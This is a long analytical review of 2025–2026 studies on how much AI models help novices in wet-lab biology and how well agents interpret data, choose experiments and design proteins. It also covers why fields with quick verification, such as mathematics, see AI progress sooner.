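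Recording each step also reduces the number of participants a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two rows from completion alone, a trial would need about 355 people in each group. Counting every step that anyone attempted would reduce this to about 210. Late steps contribute little to this reduction because most people fail before reaching them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends avoiding this problem by dividing the work into independent segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. In the ten-step example, everyone would then attempt all ten steps, and about 86 people per group would be enough, only a few more than Active Site had. All these numbers assume that a person's attempts are independent. Someone who struggles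 with one step is likely to struggle with others, so a real trial would need more people.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was far too small to measure an effect. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with o1 and one without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the total with o1 was four out of five. The paper gives a total of three out of five for the internet-only group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates may be higher than either group would have managed alone.

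In the pilot, five of the six failures on the first attempt came on the second day, so a larger study could look for an effect on that day. In an earlier version of the exercise, a model that used audio and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This stopped when the researchers switched to o1, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

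People who do better with AI at intermediate steps may still not complete the whole task more often. If only 10% of people can pass one of ten steps and models don't help with it, completion can't exceed 10%, however good people become at the other nine. Participants can also run out of time. Those who are ahead after eight weeks might finish in twelve, or they might all get stuck at the same point. To predict from step data when models will start to raise completion rates, a forecaster has to know which step stops the most people and whether newer models help with it.

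### Planning errors in the DNA assembly task

Many participants in Active Site's DNA assembly task went wrong before the bench work began. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND produced the analysis jointly.

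Participants first had to plan which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on this step because they expected models to be good at it, because an error would ruin everything that followed, and because they could see in the notebooks what participants had done.

In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials requested the right ones. But many of them asked for several options, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

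| Number of the 77 people with models who | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the reanalysis, 31 people failed because their plan was wrong, and 17 failed despite having a workable one. Of those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. In the original count, 21% of the people with the right materials succeeded, which had made bench work look like the main obstacle.

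Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. These models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and they were much worse at handling poorly written prompts. Beginners are likely to write such prompts because they may not know which details matter.

The recount has weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% as an upper estimate, since people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Using the last attempt could also exaggerate the number of planning errors, because someone who failed at the bench with a workable plan and then switched to an unworkable one would count as a planning failure. The wrong plans also can't all be attributed to the models, because we don't know how many people would have planned correctly on their own. The internet-only group did about as well at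 this task, so the models' advice was probably no better overall than what people could find online.

The recount also shows that a step measure can mislead if it is too easy to pass. Requesting the right materials counted as success even when the request included several wrong ones, so 23 people appeared to be on track when they were not.

### Hands-on skill or wrong advice?

Researchers disagree about why the models didn't help more. One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The other is that the models gave bad advice. The answer affects how soon AI might become useful at the bench, because better models can correct bad advice quickly, but better written advice may do little for novices who lack hands-on skill.

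The trial is good evidence that hands-on skill matters. More than half of the people who had a workable plan for DNA assembly still failed. Only 18% of those with models succeeded at virus production. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at cell culture. During the trial, people using the models became less confident in them, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

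The results across tasks suggest that hands-on skill was not the main obstacle. If it were, models should have helped more with planning than with technique. But the clearest gain was in cell culture, which relies heavily on manual technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and there was no gain in DNA assembly, the task with the most planning. This may be because, as Hong and colleagues found in the transcripts, models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but frequently gave wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but didn't get to a correct request any faster.

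*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that tacit knowledge covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to spot common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented ones takes years. These estimates come from the experience of scientists at SecureBio, not from measurements. The trial supports the estimates for easier skills, since 55% of the internet-only group learned cell culture within eight weeks and without a teacher.

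Wrong advice is the better-supported explanation for much of the failure in DNA assembly, but a rough calculation shows that it doesn't explain everything. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed DNA assembly, or 32% instead of 16%. Completion of the core sequence would have risen from about 5% to about 10% if it had increased in proportion. Even with perfect plans for DNA assembly, the core sequence's completion rate couldn't have exceeded 18%, the success rate for virus production.

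The two problems also make each other worse, because a beginner may practise a technique for another week while following a plan that cannot work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can benefit more because they recognise bad advice and know what to ask next. But trained researchers, who use AI heavily, also seem to get less help from it at the bench than elsewhere, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

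### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Models of the same generation appeared to help beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available to Active Site's participants.

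Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, reports that the gaps were largest on longer and more complex tasks. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

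Ratios exaggerate the contrast with the bench trial. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports accuracy of about 5% without models and 17% with them. The ratio of those figures is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a different way of averaging. The gain is about 12 percentage points, slightly less than the 13.5-point gain in cell culture at Active Site. A fourfold gain in cell culture was impossible because 55% of people succeeded without models, and even a 100% success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high.

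However, low starting points can't explain the whole difference. At the bench, virus production and RNA measurement also had low success rates without AI models, but the observed gains were only about 1.5-fold.

The rest of the difference probably comes from what happens after the model answers. In a written test, a person can get the mark by copying out a correct answer. At the bench, they must also understand the advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. A mistake in an experimental plan can make all the later work worthless, whereas a mistake in one test question loses only one mark.

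People in both studies also failed to use the models as well as they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. Uploading more images didn't predict success in cell culture, so it is unclear how much not uploading them hurt participants' results.

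UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* was more positive about AI's value to beginners. Access to models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is compatible with the Active Site result, because writing a plan is closer to Zhang and colleagues' tasks than to carrying one out. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with models' help. This shows uplift only if people without models succeed less often, and an observer could easily underestimate what beginners can do unaided, as the 55% who managed cell culture with just the internet show.

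### Better advice in 2026, but no new bench trial

Newer models give better advice, but it is still far from perfect. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had modified a published method during real experiments, and asked nine models to make a suitable change. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and the other eight earned between 34% and 47%. Even the best of ten attempts fell short of full marks, and a beginner would have trouble telling which attempt was best.

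No published trial seems to have tested people using 2026 models at the bench, so it is not yet known whether the models' better advice leads to better experiments. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only a small improvement. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

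A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to show who is right. In a group of 77, a completion rate of 7% means five or six finishers and a rate of 10% means about eight, so chance could easily hide the difference. Success in DNA assembly would be a more sensitive test, because it could rise from 16% to as much as 32% if newer models eliminated the planning errors and people's bench skills stayed the same.

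Trials like this are also slow compared with the release of new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. METR published these figures in an essay by one of the trial's researchers, who proposes running such trials about every six months. Most of the cost is fixed, so once a trial has its participants, testing an additional model is fairly easy. A new trial could compare an older model with a newer one, as METR's pilot study in software did, to measure how much the newer model's better advice improves novices' work at the bench.

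## How well do AI agents read laboratory data and choose experiments?

Much of a biologist's work happens between experiments, where an AI agent's inability to do physical lab work matters less. An agent can interpret the results of the last experiment, choose the next one, or design something, such as a protein, for a laboratory to make and test. Evaluations published between August and November 2026 suggest that agents are much closer to being dependable at some of these tasks than at others. They are getting better at interpreting data but still make errors that are easy to miss, and they are poor at choosing experiments. Protein design may be where they are already most useful, even though most of the proteins they design don't work.

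### Reading results

On 6 November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks built from raw experimental data. OpenAI made it with Ligo, an enzyme design company. The tasks include images of gels and bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). An agent has to interpret the data, find mistakes, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

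An agent's score is the share of available points it earns on each task, averaged across tasks. With extra reasoning allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because over 100 tasks it would be more than three standard errors even if every task were scored all or nothing.

The remaining failures would be hard to notice from the answer alone. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in a gel image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean the model's judgement is reliable in a laboratory. It says the model could still improve at reading images, checking controls and taking account of how an experiment was done.

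An agent can also average 66.7% of the points even if fewer than two-thirds of its answers are good enough to use. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports both average scores and pass rates for an earlier benchmark of 750 life-science tasks, where an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, passed 36.1% of the time. On 109 of the tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. Its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only tasks and 28.1% on tasks with files or links to read.

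OpenAI built both benchmarks and sells the models it tested on them, so it benefits when each new model scores higher than the last. It did, however, publish examples of Astra's mistakes.

Some readings are easier to check because the laboratory has its own result. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw files for one chemical sample. It put the purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. When comparing two measurements, Claude reported that four signals had disappeared when only two had, but it caught the mistake itself.

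Claude took about 20 minutes per file. Anthropic says this analysis typically takes a chemist half an hour to an hour per sample, but the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two measurements. If two minutes is right, then by the break-even rule even an agent that reads the data correctly would be of almost no use for that measurement, because writing the request and checking the answer would take as long as the work.

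### Choosing the next experiment

Gamow Labs, which produces data on biological experiments, built a test of laboratory decisions from real drug discovery and genomics records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes its 20 tasks, each set at a point where a laboratory had to make a decision. The agent sees the records that existed at that point, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

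Five agents each attempted every task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three scored between 18% and 30%. Overall, the agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying something but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

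This suggests that choosing is harder for agents than interpreting, but the test contains few choices of experiment. The design tasks have 61 of the 406 criteria, so there can be only three such tasks. Astra did better than its own average on the criteria for each task's core decision, meeting 12 of 23, but many of those decisions were about what existing data meant. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind's pass rates were almost the same for analysis (30.3%) and design (30.7%).

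Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in the result. The company ends its announcement by offering to produce more such tasks for partners, and demand for them depends on AI developers seeing experiment choice as a weakness that better data could fix. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, describes itself as an alternative in which scientists set the standard instead of AI developers or data vendors. Its 70 tasks are computer workflows from several sciences, and the best model in its first results, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of them.

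### Knowledge the agents didn't use

Reilly and colleagues also tested whether their hardest criteria were unreasonable. For five core decisions that every agent had got wrong, they added one sentence to each task that directed Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. Astra then got all five decisions right, and its overall score rose on every task.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
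|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Picking candidate transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare samples | 35% | 40% |

In the first task, one compound had triggered a strong early signal in dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second. Astra's hint was to rank first the experiment that could show whether the signal caused the deaths or only accompanied them.

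Chance is unlikely to explain all five reversals. If Astra had a 30% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without a hint, it would get all five right about 0.2% of the time. Even at 50%, it would do so about 3% of the time. But Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task only once and report no second attempts without hints for comparison.

They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That seems right for these five decisions, since the hints added no biology. But whoever wrote the hints knew the answers and so knew which evidence mattered. A scientist using the agent wouldn't have that advantage, and one who already knew where to look might not need the agent.

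A fairer test would use general advice written in advance, such as always preferring an experiment that separates cause from coincidence, and try it on new tasks. If scores rose as much as they did here, the problem would mostly be that agents don't use an ability they already have, and better prompts or training might fix that within months. If advice helped only when someone tailored it to the task, the agents would still lack the judgement that makes an expert's choice valuable. A benchmark that reported scores with and without general advice could therefore give early warning that agents are close to becoming useful.

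### Is the laboratory's decision the right standard?

A laboratory's choice of experiment may depend on its budget, its equipment or who is available, and the records may not include any of these. Two good laboratories might also choose different experiments from the same evidence. An agent's agreement with the laboratory is therefore only a rough measure of a good decision, especially if nobody checks how the decision turned out.

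The agents tended to miss the same criteria. All of them missed the same 182 of the 406, but if their failures had been unrelated, they would all have missed only about 59. The agents may share blind spots, or some criteria may depend on things that nobody could infer from the records. The hints support the first explanation for five decisions. Scores from biologists who hadn't seen the answers would help decide between the explanations for the rest, but Reilly and colleagues don't give any in their announcement.

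An alternative is to grade models against the results of experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers. But predicting a result is different from choosing an experiment, because an experiment is often most worth running when its result is hard to predict.

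AI Scientists' Last Exam measured what agents achieve when they run a series of experiments. Seven models directed 4,079 real experiments in automated laboratories, mostly with 12 rounds to reach each target. When the task was to match a colour by mixing four ingredients, three of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 runs in Singapore met the strict standard. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met it.

Agents did much better in simulated experiments than in real ones. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimising mixtures in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. In 20 runs, the researchers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts, and models got back to their target in 12 of them. In one run, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining data from before and after the change and recovered only in the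 last round.

*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulated greenhouse where experiments took months and couldn't be undone. Across 48 sites, three low-cost language-model agents did clearly worse than a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. The agents planted in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Other methods of analysing the same data didn't produce significantly better recommendations, which suggests that the agents were worse at choosing experiments than at reading the results. Stronger models might have done better.

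### Designing proteins for a laboratory to test

Agents have had clearer success at designing minibinders, which are small proteins made to attach tightly to a target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, so finding a binder can be an early step towards a drug. In the August study, Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders with specialist programs that protein engineers already use. People approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice after the initial instructions.

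Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their target, a hit rate of 27%. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that attached. According to Anthropic's technical report, 49% of the designs that Claude ranked first for a target attached to it.

The hit rate was much lower in Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), which used an unreleased research model. The same two companies tested 211 designs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports that 17 of them (8%) met the criteria for binding, and that together these bound four of the five toxins.

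Even a hit rate of 8% can be enough, because the laboratory needs only a few working designs and can discard the rest after testing. If each design has an independent 8% chance of binding, a batch of 30 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one binder.

Horsman guesses in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) that laboratory testing in the August study cost more than $100,000. Wilke estimates in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026) that each graphics processor costs about $3 an hour, so computing would have cost roughly $200,000 if Claude used its full allowance. If testing also cost $200,000, each design would have cost about $300, and each binder about $1,100 at a hit rate of 27% or $3,800 at 8%. Even the higher figure could be cheap compared with the weeks or months of a specialist's time that Anthropic says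 each target has historically required.

More attempts don't always help, because some targets are much harder than others. Three of 90 designs worked against a target called BBF-14, one from each set of 30, but none of 90 worked against maltose-binding protein. If every design had the average 27% chance of working, 90 failures would be almost impossible.

If the test wrongly passed 1% of the designs that don't bind, false positives would make up about 3% of the reported binders at a hit rate of 27%, and about 10% at a hit rate of 8%. Adaptyv Bio reduced this risk by measuring binding in duplicate. Many biomedical experiments are less decisive than this binding test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes them as slow, costly and only partly informative. Even a true binder may need much more work to become a medicine. For example, nobody has shown that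 any of the scorpion-toxin designs neutralises venom.

### How much of the success was Claude's?

Claude also did better than entrants in an open competition to design binders for one of the targets, RBX1. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 worked, compared with 9 of 245 in the competition. Wilke, who writes about computational biology, doubts this shows that Claude is better than a human expert using the same programs. Claude may have had newer programs, and it could have looked up which methods had worked on these well-known targets. An expert had also written 16,000 words of instructions for it. Luck may also have contributed to the result.

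These objections make it hard to say how much Claude improved on what people could do. Measuring the improvement would require comparing Claude with protein engineers who had the same programs, instructions and computing budget. But an agent can be useful without contributing new science. Horsman argues that the advance is in coordinating existing programs through ordinary language, which opens the work to people who aren't experts in protein design.

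Anthropic sells Claude and chose the targets, but two other companies tested the designs, and Anthropic published its August instructions and data. The testing companies also have an interest in the work, because they sell laboratory tests and agents that produce many designs could bring them more business. One of them, Twist Bioscience, uses the project as advertising in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*.

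Choosing experiments is also easier when a laboratory can run thousands of them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 proposed experiments to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. According to DeepTech深科技, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein to about 40% below the previous best. With about 6,000 mixtures per round, GPT-5 could make many bad choices and still improve the result if a few were good.

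### Which kind of work would cross first?

AI agents should become useful first for design, wherever a laboratory can test many candidates cheaply, and they may already be useful for designing binders. Their scores for interpreting data are also rising quickly, but people will have to check their readings until they make few errors or flag doubtful readings. Agents will probably become useful last for choosing slow, expensive experiments, because they can save little time there and a bad choice can waste weeks.

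Suppose a scientist takes an hour to choose an experiment, while getting a suggestion from an agent takes 5 minutes and checking it takes 10. The scientist misses half of the bad suggestions, and each one missed wastes two working weeks. If the scientist's own choices were always good, the agent would have to be right about 98% of the time to save time overall. If 30% of the scientist's own choices also wasted two weeks, the agent would only have to be right about 53% of the time. It is therefore as important to measure how often experts choose badly as how often agents do.

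Because LabBench runs each task only once, a criterion that Astra failed could be one it never meets or one it meets half the time. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task, so ten runs of all 20 tasks would take roughly 17 hours. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a simulated-instrument benchmark that runs each task five times, totaling 1,850 runs across ten agent setups. Repeating LabBench's five hinted tasks with and without the hints would show how much of the improvement came from the hints.

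In the August protein study, Claude Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, a difficult target involved in inflammation, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Repeated campaigns are more expensive when the test is physical, but they would show whether Opus is better at this target or was lucky.

Repeats can't make up for a small number of decisions, though. Gamow Labs would need about 80 tasks instead of 20 to halve the width of Astra's interval on LabBench, and many more than three of them should involve choosing the next experiment.

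## Why do some fields cross sooner than others?

By late 2026, AI had helped prove some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, yet agents were still poor at choosing a biologist's next experiment. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, tried to measure AI's abilities in several fields on one scale. It found that AI was improving at similar rates in most of them, but from very different levels. The usual explanation is that AI becomes useful first where people can check its answers quickly and cheaply. The evidence mostly supports this, though other differences between fields could have produced much the same order.

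### Similar growth from different levels

For the comparison, METR took nine existing benchmarks with published scores for many models, estimated how long people would need for the tasks, and calculated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It ran almost no new experiments. The estimates of human time were based on anything from careful measurements to rules of thumb.

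| Kind of work | Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | Professionals timed on most tasks |
| Contest mathematics | MATH | METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions |
| Harder contest mathematics | Mock AIME | How a contestant should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | Kwa's rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes, depending on difficulty |
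| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times |
| Using a computer by screen and mouse | OSWorld | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for people's failures |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Distance driven before a person took over, converted to time |

In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the leading models had horizons ranging from 50 minutes to more than 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put that work roughly two years behind. Horizons for driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

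A slow growth rate delays a field far more than a low starting level does. A 50-fold improvement requires 5.6 doublings, which take less than two years at four months each but more than nine years at 20 months each.

These levels are now out of date. METR's software horizon was around 100 minutes at the time, and by November 2026 it had reached about a working week, according to the press report that Faisal cites. If the horizon for computer use was two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by then. That is only an extrapolation, because nobody seems to have converted newer scores into horizons, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 lists computer use among the model's improvements.

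Some fields don't fit on the scale. For example, the length of a video has little effect on how often models answer questions about it correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR left such benchmarks out of its main analysis.

The comparison also can't show why fields differ, because it includes hardly any work that is expensive to check. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks. It adds that people may build benchmarks for the fields where they expect progress soon. The comparison includes nothing like management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

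### How quick checks help

Quick, easy checking helps AI during both training and use. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of scored attempts, and a program that scores one attempt per minute can score about 20,000 in the two weeks that a single laboratory experiment might take. Users can also run the system many times and discard the failures, so it can be worth using even if fewer than 1% of its attempts succeed.

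Time horizons give some indication of how much each explanation matters. METR scores single attempts, so the growth in its software horizons can't come from users picking the best of many tries. Agents can run tests within an attempt, but most of the growth probably comes from better models, as the training explanation predicts.

Biomedicine lacks both advantages. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedical research, where feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy. Delay slows progress most when each attempt depends on the result of the last. A hundred rounds of revision take less than two hours if each check takes a minute, but almost four years if each round needs a two-week experiment.

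Noise also makes experimental results harder to check. If an experiment gives the right result 70% of the time, a researcher who goes by the majority would need about 15 independent runs to be right 95% of the time, whereas a proof checker needs to run only once. Laboratories can do many runs in parallel, but they have to pay for each one.

Within biology, agents have had their clearest success in protein design. This exception is informative because laboratories can test hundreds of designs at once and get fairly decisive results.

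Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. This pattern could appear even if the models were no better in those areas, because discoveries there are confirmed sooner. If AI had equally good ideas in mathematics and medicine on the same day, mathematicians might confirm theirs within a week while doctors waited years for a trial, so a list of confirmed discoveries would favour mathematics. Comparing success rates among ideas that people have finished testing would avoid this bias.

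### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can progress in a field where results are easy to check. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. A version of Gemini reached the gold standard a year later, as the physicist Matthew Schwartz recounts in *Vibe physics*. By summer 2026, according to Anthropic, AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month. These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, some of which had been open for decades.

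On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

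A computer program has confirmed that every step of the Navier–Stokes proof follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the theorem in the program is the one they meant, but a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. Searches on this scale would be impractical if people had to read everything. If each of the 10,000 agents had produced one argument that took an expert an hour to reject, the reading would have taken about five working years.

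Credit for the result is disputed. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, less of the idea came from AI, but this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

Programs that check proofs have existed for decades, and for most of that time AI was very bad at writing proofs for them, so easy checking can't explain when this crossing happened. Checking made a difference once models could occasionally produce a good argument, because more attempts then meant more theorems. A field can therefore have an excellent way to check results for years without AI becoming useful in it.

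Automatic checks aren't always necessary either. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on a problem about jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly turns rigid. They asked Claude for a solution and got a proof full of errors, but its approach looked promising, and they turned it into a surprisingly simple answer, as Lee reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (2026). Their expertise let them find the useful part of a proof that an automatic checker would simply have rejected.

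Mathematics also has nearly every other advantage a field could have. It has a large published literature, it needs no equipment, and its problems can often be stated completely in a few lines. Finding out how much easy checking contributes requires looking at work with only some of these advantages.

### Work that needs judgement

Some of that work needs no equipment, but there is no quick way to tell who is right. In June 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that no public model it had previously evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, METR saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise.

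The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included more tasks of this kind. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. That is hard to reconcile with METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own wording is the safer guide, and it suggests that AI has improved noticeably at this work in a year but is still marginal.

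In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September. The standard in such tasks is human opinion, so some of a model's apparent errors could be the raters' mistakes. This makes progress harder to measure and to train for, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

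People also graded the November test in which none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two models with similar scores on automatically graded work can therefore differ by 17 points on work that people have to judge.

The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Where there is no easy way to check results, having a model judge them is therefore of limited help, because a model that overrates its own work would let through many of the failures that a user wants to discard.

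The weakest results come from a test of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

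The human score of 77% suggests that experts often disagree about which proposal is better, so a perfect score may not be possible. A model that scores 60% has covered over a third of the distance from guessing to human performance. Still, it is striking that newer models did not improve on this task in a year of large gains in coding and mathematics.

### Good judgement with fast feedback

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a very different picture of AI's research judgement. It set eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by the 24 human experts recruited for the study.

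That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If growth was steady, the best model in December was less than a third as efficient as the best human attempts, and models overtook those attempts around June 2026. In this kind of work, as in mathematics, models went from clearly worse than experts to clearly better in less than a year.

The result shows that AI can do some work that needs judgement. Choosing an experiment needs judgement, and biology agents do it poorly. But an AI experiment runs on a computer and returns a result that can guide the next choice, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to judge proposals without seeing how any of them turned out. Developers can also train models on large numbers of AI experiments, but nobody can run thousands of research proposals to see which are good. This comparison is better evidence than the mathematics case that fields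 cross sooner when work is easy to check, because the two tests concern closely related kinds of AI research.

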